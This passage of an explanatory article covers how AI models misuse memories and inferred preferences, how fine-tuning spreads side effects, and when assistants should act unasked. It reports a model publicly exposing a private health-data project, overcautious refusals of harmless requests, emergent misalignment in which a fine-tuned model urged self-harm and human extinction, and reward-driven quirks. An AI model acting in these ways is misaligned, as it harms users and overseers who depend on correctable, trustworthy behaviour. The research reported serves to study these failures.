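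An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 with settings that a user's traits could influence. Dabas and colleagues induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 others. In one test, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a private code project public, although US health privacy law covered its contents.

Memory software often makes this worse by storing a preference without its context, so a remark about novels can become a general instruction to be quick. Lessons about tasks similarly lose their conditions when a model rewrites them. In Llama 3.3 70B, the misleading memories shifted the network's activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to act on the trait. Counteracting that shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

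Neither of the simpler defences was enough. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of bad settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter removed every misleading memory from the benchmark, where private life and work never overlap, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the filter was supposed to keep the fact that a user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer because it implies vegetarian meals, although that inference is itself a guess, similar to the one about golf.

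### Preferences that have lapsed

If a user told a chatbot six months ago that they were training for a marathon, and has since torn a knee ligament without mentioning it, the chatbot will still plan meals for an athlete. Venkatachary warns that Gemini might likewise suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests in data covering 30 days for each user. About 77% kept recurring, 8% were growing, 13% were fading and 1% were short bursts. The share that was fading or brief, roughly one in seven, would presumably be higher over a year.

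Models also relied on interests that had expired, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.7% of cases with a written memory and 51.4% with Mem0, which retrieves individual facts. A retrieved fact can match the topic and still be out of date. Agents that searched the full records used expired interests in 37% to 40% of cases, so access to the evidence didn't solve the problem either.

Telling the assistant about a change doesn't always help. In another of Google's examples, a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

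### Learning from a series of choices

An assistant can also fail to learn from what a user does. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated users who chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After every round, the model had to predict the user's choices from new sets of flights.

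For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program that works as an ideal learner. It starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Who made the predictions | Correct after one choice | Correct after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
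| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on the ideal learner's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal learner | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models improved little or not at all after the first choice. Extending the test to 30 rounds or asking for step-by-step reasoning made no meaningful difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. They start from a reasonable base rate but don't adjust it to the user's choices.

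One version of Gemma learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. Another learned from the ideal learner's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds, and it did much better than the first. A likely reason is that the early rounds don't provide enough evidence to identify the right flight, so training on the right answer rewards picks that the evidence doesn't support. The ideal learner's recommendation is the best guess available at that point.

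The skill carried over to tasks outside the training data. Training on the guesses raised Gemma's score from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real shopping products.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same Gemma models. The version trained on guesses agreed with the ideal learner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on answers. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one had no significant effect on either model, but replacing three did. An occasional odd choice therefore need not mislead an assistant that has learned to weigh several choices together.

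Real people were harder to predict. In a test with 500 participants, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because many people share preferences, such as for cheaper flights, but they didn't improve. The trained models improved, but only some overtook their untrained versions. Many participants chose flights that contradicted their own stated preferences, which limited how well any method could do. The models trained on guesses beat the ideal learner in this test because its calculation assumed consistent users. Qiu and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 9 billion weights and leave open whether larger models or ones trained to reason would benefit as much.

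### What to store, and when

A designer can store an event, such as a visit to a golf course, or the trait that a model infers from it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 read about 417,000 tokens per question with the full history and about 5,000 with a written memory. As with lessons about tasks, a workable compromise is to store a short inference with a link to the events behind it. The memory entries in *AlpsBench* partly do this. Each contains the user's exact statement, a confidence level and a label showing whether the user stated the preference or only implied it.

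An entry also needs a date and a scope. A date gives the assistant a reason to doubt an old marathon plan, and a scope can keep a diet out of holiday tips. A reviewer for Android Authority complained that Gemini doesn't separate the "work me" from the "personal me". For the father at the golf course, a good entry might read:

> From March to June, the user spent most Saturdays at a golf course, usually with his son. He may go only for his son. Use this for planning family weekends, but don't suggest golf for the user himself unless he says he plays. Check whether it still applies in September.

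A written scope helps only if the model follows it. Dabas and colleagues put memories directly into the prompt, and the models misapplied them even though each memory's private context was clear. For important tools, it would be safer to have a program withhold private memories altogether.

Asking the user can settle in seconds a question that hundreds of photos can't answer. In the flight task, from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the assistant could either guess which flight the user wanted or ask for another description. But models don't always ask good questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tested whether four small or older models could discover simulated users' hidden preferences by questioning them, and success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai but avoided spicy food.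 GPT-4o-mini found out about the spicy food with its third question, while Qwen 2.5 7B needed five because it first asked about regional dishes and festivals.

The remaining option is to wait for more evidence. Jiang and colleagues set thresholds when they built their user profiles. An explicit action, such as a like, counted as one point towards a preference, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counted as half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term one needed only 3. A single skipped post counted for nothing, since the user might just have been busy. This is sensibly cautious, but counting events wouldn't prevent the golf mistake. If each photo counted as an implicit sign of interest, a hundred of them would reach 50 points. A better threshold would count separate occasions and require some evidence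 against the obvious alternative explanations.

Google says little in its documentation about when an inference becomes a memory. Users have to turn Personal Intelligence on, and Gemini then searches the connected apps for information relevant to a request, so it may make many of its inferences only when it answers. Users can also tell it to remember something, such as a preference for window seats. Google says that Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but doesn't state in either of its two documents how much evidence an inference needs or when it expires. Google has since extended the feature to free users in the United States, as it announced in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*.

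The controls described in the press report mostly work after the assistant has stored the information. Google lets users stop specific information from resurfacing, and Microsoft lets them edit or delete individual memories. These options help people who know what the assistant has stored, but many users never check.

### How people judge inferences about themselves

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish a memory, which records something the user said, from an inference, which goes beyond it. They built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and shows the messages each one is based on. In their illustration, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and offers to finish some work that evening. The tool infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill, which is a high level of confidence to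 base on a couple of messages.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. On average they reacted with more curiosity and interest than distress, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some inferences seemed wrong or distorted, while others were accurate but participants wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps using them.

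A sample of eighteen people is too small to show how common these attitudes are, and people willing to share their chat history with researchers may be unusually relaxed about privacy. The participants were also viewing inferences on a screen. Someone who finds it interesting that a chatbot has inferred their divorce may still be annoyed when the chatbot mentions it in every conversation, as Del Rosario was.

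### The case for guessing early

People dislike repeating themselves. Woodward calls personalisation "a top user request" and describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing his tyre size. Gemini suggested tyres for his minivan, including an all-weather set because his photos showed family road trips, and found his number plate in another picture. Del Rosario still likes it when his chatbot remembers that his children need car seats. An assistant that waited until it was certain of every preference would have to ask for such details repeatedly, and people seldom think to mention everything that matters.

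Early observations can also be the most informative. In the flight task, the ideal learner went from 33% to 58% after a single choice, and the next four choices together added only 23 points. An assistant that ignored the first choice would have missed about half of what it could learn. Simulated users are more consistent than real ones, so a real person's first choice is probably less informative, though still useful.

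A wrong guess does little harm if the user can see it and nothing happens without their consent. After two Monday coffee orders, the assistant can put coffee at the top of the list on the third Monday, and a user who doesn't want any will scroll past it. Ordering the coffee without being asked requires much more confidence.

Guesses are more dangerous when the user can't see them, even if they seem minor. The press report gives a hypothetical example of someone who once told a chatbot that they were stressed about money. Weeks later they ask for career advice, and the chatbot steers them towards higher-paid jobs instead of ones that might suit them better. They can't correct the assumption because they don't know the chatbot made it.

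## Correcting a model by training on a few examples

The remedies so far change what a model reads, such as its instructions, lessons or memories, but a developer can also change the model itself. If a model puts emojis in emails to a user's boss, the developer can train it on a few corrected emails. The training changes the model's weights, so it behaves differently without a reminder in the prompt. But the model may also stop using emojis in messages to friends, where nobody objected to them. This side effect is harder to undo than a bad lesson, because a developer can delete a lesson but can't find and remove one unwanted habit among billions of weights.

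### Why a training step has no scope

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, consists of many small steps. Each step measures the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it:

θ′ = θ − η∇*L*(*x*).

Here θ stands for the weights, *L*(*x*) for the loss on the corrected example *x*, and ∇*L*(*x*) for the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Engineers also call the step size η a learning rate, although it applies to weights rather than to an estimate.

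Every prompt goes through the same weights, so the step also affects the answer to any other prompt *x*′. If *s*(*x*′) is the log-probability of the old answer to that prompt, it changes by about

Δ*s*(*x*′) ≈ −η ∇*L*(*x*) · ∇*s*(*x*′).

The dot product measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights. The developer chooses the example and the desired answer, but the model's earlier training determines the overlap.

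Suppose a tiny model scores emoji use by adding two weights, one for "this is an email" and one for "the reader is the boss". An email to the boss uses both. Training that lowers that email's score by 2 lowers each weight by 1, so the score for an email to a friend also falls by 1, although none of the training examples involved friends. A smaller step would shrink both changes in proportion. But if the developer adds an example of an email to a friend and requires its score to stay the same, the only solution is to leave the "email" weight alone and lower the "boss" weight by 2, so the change applies only when the reader is the boss.

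### Training for change and for no change

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this problem and a method built on the same idea. The developer writes one sentence of feedback, for example that answers to specific Python coding questions should contain only code, without explanations. GPT-4 then lists categories of prompts where the feedback might matter and writes two kinds of prompt for each. The feedback applies to the first kind, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. The second kind is similar but falls outside the feedback, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A third set of prompts, unrelated to the feedback, comes from an existing collection and covers subjects like the Haitian revolution.

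The model answers all the prompts as it normally would. Where the feedback applies, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback, and training teaches it to prefer the revision. On the other two sets, training teaches it to reproduce its original answers. The total loss is

*L* = *L*_change(applies) + λ₁ *L*_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ *L*_keep(similar),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the training protects old behaviour.

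Stephan and colleagues tested this method, called C3PO, on 100 pieces of feedback with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They scored each answer from −1 to 1 by how much better it followed the feedback than the original model's answer did.

| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes where it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
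| Training to imitate revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with no-change examples | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training to prefer revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO (the same, with no-change examples) | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The last two rows show the effect of the no-change examples. Without them, the model changed a great deal where it shouldn't have and followed the feedback less well where it should have. The protection against unwanted changes can also be too strict. When Stephan and colleagues made the model match the original model's full probabilities on the no-change prompts, rather than just its answers, it followed the feedback much less.

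The second column averages the size of each difference regardless of direction, so random variation between two answers counts as change, and even an untouched model might not score zero. It also measures change only in whatever the feedback was about, so a model that became worse at arithmetic after the emoji correction would score no worse. The test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, so the score misses side effects in categories that GPT-4 did not generate.

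Researchers have since developed many ways to protect old behaviour. *InstructReplay* (2026) lists penalties for changing important weights, training that matches the old model's outputs, and mixing in examples of earlier tasks. These methods don't determine how widely a particular piece of feedback should apply, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) address in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system splits a user's reply into parts and sorts them by comparing each with the original request. Suppose a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and then asks for an unrelated poem. The correction becomes part of the model's default behaviour, because every good answer to the original request needed it. The request for an analogy goes to a second component, which reads each new answer and decides whether to revise it. The system learns nothing from the request for a poem.

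Only about a fifth of the parts of real users' feedback justified a change in default behaviour. The second component also had to learn when to do nothing. With the full method, a model with 14 billion weights scored 69.7% on an instruction-following test. When Li and colleagues left out the training examples whose correct response was "keep", the score fell to 57.6%, about eight points below the model's score before any of this training.

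### Emergent misalignment

A correction to how a model writes emails to a user's boss can change how it writes all emails, and corrections can spread much further than that. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

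*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how far the behaviour spread, because selected questions tend to be the ones with striking answers.

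In the most informative control, the prompts asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course. Training on that version largely removed the effect. Since the code was the same, the model must have learned from the reason for writing it. A teacher might write insecure code for a course, but only a careless or malicious person would give it to someone who wanted ordinary help.

This suggests treating the training examples as evidence about their author. An author who only writes bad code and one who harms people in general would both fit 6,000 examples of bad code. The examples can't rule out the broader description because the researchers chose to ask only about code, just as hand-picked Texan cities couldn't rule out "US cities". The choice between the two then depends on the model's prior, and a model trained on many stories about villains has already learned about characters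 who do harm in every field.

Studies of models' internal activity support this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity, which it calls a "toxic persona", that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related patterns in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened these patterns, and adding a single one to a well-behaved model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

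Nadaf tested whether such a persona exists before the harmful training. He gave an ordinary 14-billion-weight model the same answer twice, with an instruction describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects had a set of directions in common. He then trained the model on harmful examples while removing those directions from its activity, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random set of directions of the same size changed nothing, and adding the shared directions to the untrained model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

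This is the best explanation so far, but it is far from settled. Blocking the core also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so Nadaf hasn't shown that the two can be separated. In his version of the security-course control, models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of what the theory predicts. Rates this low in one model can't refute the original result, but Domingues and colleagues also call the cause an open question.

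*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths matched, training could again move the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. A developer who repairs a model with a handful of good answers should therefore check that those answers don't also differ from the bad ones in length or format.

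### Why gentler training doesn't help much

An obvious precaution is to train less, with smaller steps or fewer examples. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by training five models on unsafe advice in one field and measuring unsafe answers in others. They converted each rate to a position on the normal curve, where 50% is 0, 84% is 1 and 16% is −1, and found that the results fell close to a straight line:

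position in the new field ≈ α + β × position in the trained field.

Changing the step size, the length of training or the usual penalties on large weights mostly did not alter how far the bad advice spread for a given amount of learning. It spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise tried different training schedules and found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task as well but behaved better elsewhere.

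Choosing which layers to train did change the slope β. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time and unsafe do-it-yourself advice 16% of the time. If training raises the first figure to 84%, the second rises to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. The shallower slope is a useful improvement, but unsafe advice still spreads. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, spread almost completely to other fields whichever layers they trained.

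### One mathematics problem

A developer may also want a model to generalise widely from one example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on 1,209 problems.

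In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training makes the better attempts more likely. Here each group had eight attempts, with a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and each attempt's weight in training was

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the rewards. Training on the single problem also gave the model far more than one observation, since it attempted the problem 1,024 times per step for well over a thousand steps.

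The model can't have learned much mathematics from the problem itself. Another problem that worked equally well was to find the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model already answered 12.7 in most attempts, more accurate than the 12.8 in the answer key. Wang and colleagues also trained the model without any reward for correct answers, using only the part of the loss that encourages varied output, and its MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. The model did learn to finish its answers. Before training, it sometimes filled the space with a repeated word and gave no answer. The researchers acknowledge that such repairs may explain most of the gain for some problems, though not for the sail problem.

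A version of the same model that had already been instruction-tuned improved only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 40.8% to 45.8%. These results also suggest that training on one problem mostly brought out abilities that the first model had but seldom used.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the result to other sciences in *One Sample to Rule Them All*. Training Qwen2.5-7B on one elementary algebra problem raised its average score across subjects including physics, chemistry and biology from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 19.5% after training on thousands of problems. However, putting the one problem in the prompt without any training raised the average to 19.4%, achieving more than half of the gain from training on it.

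Training can raise a model's score even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a larger Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) built a new test that the models couldn't have seen, and only correct rewards consistently improved scores on it. Other researchers attribute the gains to a quirk of the training method that reinforces whatever style of reasoning the model already uses most, or to the strength of the model itself.

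*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of one OLMo model, saved at different stages of its original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, and since the data were identical, the difference must have come from the models.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a small model's first-try accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during training, but even before training it could solve 94.5% of the problems in at least one of 256 tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) argues that this isn't a fixed limit of the method. In simulated tasks where a model had to learn to switch tools after its own failures, the outcome depended on the expected number of groups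 of attempts that included a success with the new tool. When that number was near the threshold, whether the model learned to switch depended on chance, so a single training run could mislead in either direction.

With both the villain and the mathematician, a narrow set of examples brought out a broad way of behaving that the model already contained. Nothing in the training method distinguished a welcome way of behaving from a harmful one.

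### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can overcorrect, so a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to how developers write the refusals used in training, which typically contain a statement that the model won't help and the reason. Training on the reason alone reduced false refusals, while the models kept their general abilities and stayed about as safe against prompts designed to trick them.

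One plausible reason is that a stock opening such as "I can't help with that" is the same in every example, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a few alarming words. A rationale has to mention what is harmful, which is hard to do with a fixed routine. The experiments included Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small and old model, so a developer with a larger model should repeat the comparison before relying on the result.

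### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare example of a developer publishing a detailed account of its own training mistakes. It explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI didn't find this alarming until mentions of the creatures became even more common in GPT-5.4.

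Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, that is nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creatures and found that the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt.

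Training on the model's own output probably strengthened its habit of mentioning goblins. Some rewarded answers contained goblins, the model then mentioned them more often, and some of those answers became training examples for later models. OpenAI found many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. The company removed the reward, filtered the data and used its coding tool's instructions to tell GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning the creatures. Filtering took some judgement because raccoons and pigeons were also part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

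OpenAI bases its explanation on trends that match well, but it didn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The case also shows how ordinary tests can miss a side effect, since no benchmark measured how often goblins appeared and so no score fell.

### Testing where nothing should change

A developer who tests only the corrected behaviour will miss all of these problems. Each correction needs a second set of tests where the right result is no change, just as a null test needs data with no pattern. For the emoji correction, the two sets might look like this:

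| Test prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Email to the boss, worded differently from the training examples | No emojis |
| Email to the boss in another language | No emojis |
| Email to a friend | Same as before |
| Birthday message to a colleague | Same as before |
| Question about what an emoji means | Same as before |
| History question or arithmetic problem | Same as before |

The first two rows check that the correction applies beyond the training emails, since a model that had memorised those emails would pass all the other rows. The next three are the most useful because they share something with the training examples. None of these prompts should appear in the training data, even as no-change examples.

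Checking that the corrected model behaves the "same as before" requires comparing it with the original. Because answers vary from run to run, the developer should also run the original twice on every prompt and measure how often its two answers differ. If the original's emoji use differs between runs in 4% of cases, and the corrected model's differs from the original's in 5%, there is little sign of a side effect. A clean result on a few prompts is weak evidence, and even 300 cases without a fault are consistent with a true fault rate of up to about 1.2%.

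In their test for emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models for 12 of their 13 harmful training sets, using the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the harmful answers caused it, not the prompts or the further training itself. A developer can make the same comparison by training one copy of the model on the corrected emails and another on the original ones. Damage that appears only in the first copy comes from the correction, while damage in both comes from the training procedure.

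They also measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, along with ability, coherence and refusals, because models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in quite different ways. They warn that some repairs only hide the problem until a particular context brings it back. It is therefore worth including prompts that copy the layout and tone of the training examples but ask for something else, and on which the model's behaviour should not change.

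If the model fails a no-change test, the developer can add similar cases to the training data as examples where its behaviour should stay the same, then train again from the original model. The developer also needs new test prompts, because the old ones are no longer a fair test once they have guided the training.

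## Deciding how strongly to act on an apparent regularity

Once a system has written a lesson or inferred a preference, it still has to decide what to do about it. The decision depends on how probable the rule is and on what the system stands to gain or lose by following it, so a system can have good reason to act on a rule it doubts or to hold back when it is fairly sure.

Suppose a user orders groceries on two Mondays in a row, and a shopping assistant has to decide what to do on the third. One user in ten has a Monday habit and orders on 90% of Mondays, while everyone else orders on 20%. A Monday order is therefore 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely from a user with the habit, so each one multiplies the odds of a habit by 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 2.25 to 1 (a probability of 69%) after two orders, and reach about 10 to 1 (91%) after three.

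### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the rule holds. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *B* if the rule is true and loses *C* if it is false. The expected gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If a suggestion gains 4 when the user has a Monday habit and loses 1 when they don't, the assistant should make it if the probability of a habit is above 1/5, or 20%. Placing the order unasked might gain 5, because it also saves the user a tap, but lose 40 if the user has to deal with unwanted food, so the probability must be above 40/45, or about 89%. Two Mondays are enough evidence to suggest the order but not to place it unasked.

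Both figures are averages, so *B* has to include the one Monday in ten when a user with the habit doesn't want groceries, and *C* has to include the one Monday in five when a user without the habit would have ordered anyway.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used the same reasoning for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's emails and offered to put meetings in the calendar. He gave a value to each of four outcomes (acting or not, when the user wants help or doesn't) and found how likely it must be that the user wants help for acting and not acting to be worth the same. This threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because an interruption does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more by not getting help.

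The 89% figure compares ordering without asking only with doing nothing. The assistant could also make a suggestion. Compared with a suggestion, an unasked order gains just 1 more if the habit is real (5 instead of 4) but loses 39 more if it isn't, so the same formula raises the threshold to 39/40, or 97.5%. At 91%, after three Mondays, an unasked order averages about 1 unit more than doing nothing, but a suggestion averages about 3.6 more. Horvitz likewise found that adding the option of asking the user split his single threshold into two, with inaction below the lower one, a question in between and automatic action only above the upper one.

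Nobody knows these losses precisely, but rough figures are enough. If the loss from an unwanted order were 20 instead of 40, the upper threshold would be 95%, and the assistant would need four Mondays to reach it. If the loss were 80, the threshold would be about 99%, and the assistant would need five.

### When any weekday would have counted

If the assistant would have noticed a habit on any day of the week, the 10% has to be split across seven possible habits, which leaves about 1.4% for Monday. Two Monday orders then raise the probability of a Monday habit to only 23%.

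| Monday orders in a row | Only Monday considered | Any weekday considered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 33% | 6% |
| 2 | 69% | 23% |
| 3 | 91% | 57% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 96% |

The wider search hardly affects the case for a suggestion, which is still just worth making at 23%. But the assistant would now need six Mondays instead of four before placing a final order unasked.

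### Between ignoring a rule and obeying it

An assistant has several options between doing nothing and placing a final order. *Vision*, a paper by An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), lists acting, suggesting, asking, continuing to observe, choosing a reversible alternative and staying silent. The paper proposes ideas for home assistants but does not test them. Five responses are useful for a rule inferred from a few events.

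The mildest response is to note the apparent regularity. The assistant records two Monday orders, with their dates, and changes nothing the user can see. This has almost no downside as long as the note contains the orders and not a conclusion such as "shops on Mondays". It also keeps the other options open. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of assistants that act unprompted, treats waiting as having its own value. Here, waiting is useful because another Monday will either support the rule or count against it.

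Next comes the suggestion, which at 20% needs the least evidence of any response the user sees on a single Monday.

Answering a question takes more thought than responding to a suggestion, but the answer also applies to later weeks. Suppose the burden on the user is 1 for each suggestion and 2 for a question, whatever the answer, and a yes lets the assistant place orders worth 5 a week. If *p* is the probability of a yes, then for a single Monday a suggestion is worth 5*p* − 1 on average and a question 5*p* − 2, so the suggestion is better. Over four Mondays, four suggestions are worth 20*p* − 4 and one question is worth 20*p* − 2, so the question is better, and it is worth asking whenever *p* is above 10%. This assumes that the user answers accurately and that the assistant learns nothing from how the user responds to its suggestions.

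Even with that low figure, the assistant should not ask about everything. As *Proactive Service Agents* points out, a question gives useful information only if the answer could change what the assistant does. A dozen questions in a week also do more than twelve times as much harm as one, because users start to ignore them. An and colleagues propose letting users set a budget for questions.

The assistant can also act on the rule reversibly, by placing an order that the user can cancel until noon. If that cuts the loss from 40 to 6, the threshold for ordering rather than doing nothing falls to 6/11, or 55%. The threshold for ordering rather than making a suggestion is 5/6, or 83%, which the assistant reaches after three Mondays. Making the order cancellable helps this assistant more than another week of data would. If a cancellable order gains as much as a final one, it is always the better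 choice, so the 97.5% threshold matters only where cancelling is impossible.

The strongest response is to adopt the rule, and then it should have an expiry date.

| Response | Loss if no habit | Gain if habit | Better than nothing above | Better than suggesting above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an order | 1 | 4 | 20% | – |
| Place an order the user can cancel | 6 | 5 | 55% | 83% |
| Place a final order | 40 | 5 | 89% | 97.5% |

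LookOut could also do just part of a task. If it identified an email as being about a meeting but couldn't find the day, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. The grocery assistant could similarly fill the basket with only the three items that appeared in both orders.

Developers can build limits on the model's actions into the software instead of trusting the model to follow them. While the assistant in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) watches the user, it has read-only tools and can only wait or propose something. It gets tools that can make changes only after the user accepts the proposal.

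Users also differ in how much they want an assistant to do. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a preference in its own right, such as "Always ask before purchases over $50". Such a rule overrides the calculation. They also point out that early mistakes are especially harmful, because users who lose trust in an assistant turn off its unprompted help. The loss *C* is therefore higher for new users, about whom the assistant also has the least evidence.

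The same probability can call for different responses. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that a user wants groceries this Monday at 50%. For a new user, the figure comes from other customers, and a question could quickly move it towards 0% or 100%. For someone who has ordered on 50 of the last 100 Mondays, the figure reflects how that person shops, and asking about their habits would not help. An and colleagues suggest that in the second case the assistant should stop looking for a fixed preference, and choose the most reversible option or ask only when a lot is at stake.

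### What moves a rule up or down

Users with the habit skip 10% of Mondays and users without it skip 80%, so a Monday without an order divides the odds that the user has the habit by 8. A miss after three orders lowers the probability from 91% to 56%, so the assistant should return from placing cancellable orders to making suggestions. A miss changes the odds more than an order does because users with the habit rarely skip a Monday, while users without it order fairly often.

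Once the assistant starts acting, its own actions weaken the evidence. Suppose a user with the habit accepts a suggested order 95% of the time, and a user without it accepts 50% of the time because the suggestion is convenient. An accepted suggestion then multiplies the odds of a habit by 1.9 instead of 4.5. If the assistant places the order itself, the order appears in the log whether or not the user has a habit, so the log entry provides no evidence of one. An assistant that counts its own orders will grow more certain every week of a habit it has created. Only the user's reactions still provide evidence, and a failure to cancel is weak evidence because many people don't check.

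A plain statement from the user usually outweighs all of this. An and colleagues propose that the assistant should show what a suggestion is based on, such as acceptances on the last three workdays, next to short corrections like "not true for me" or "only when I am alone". The second correction is especially useful because it narrows the rule instead of deleting it.

### Checking after every event

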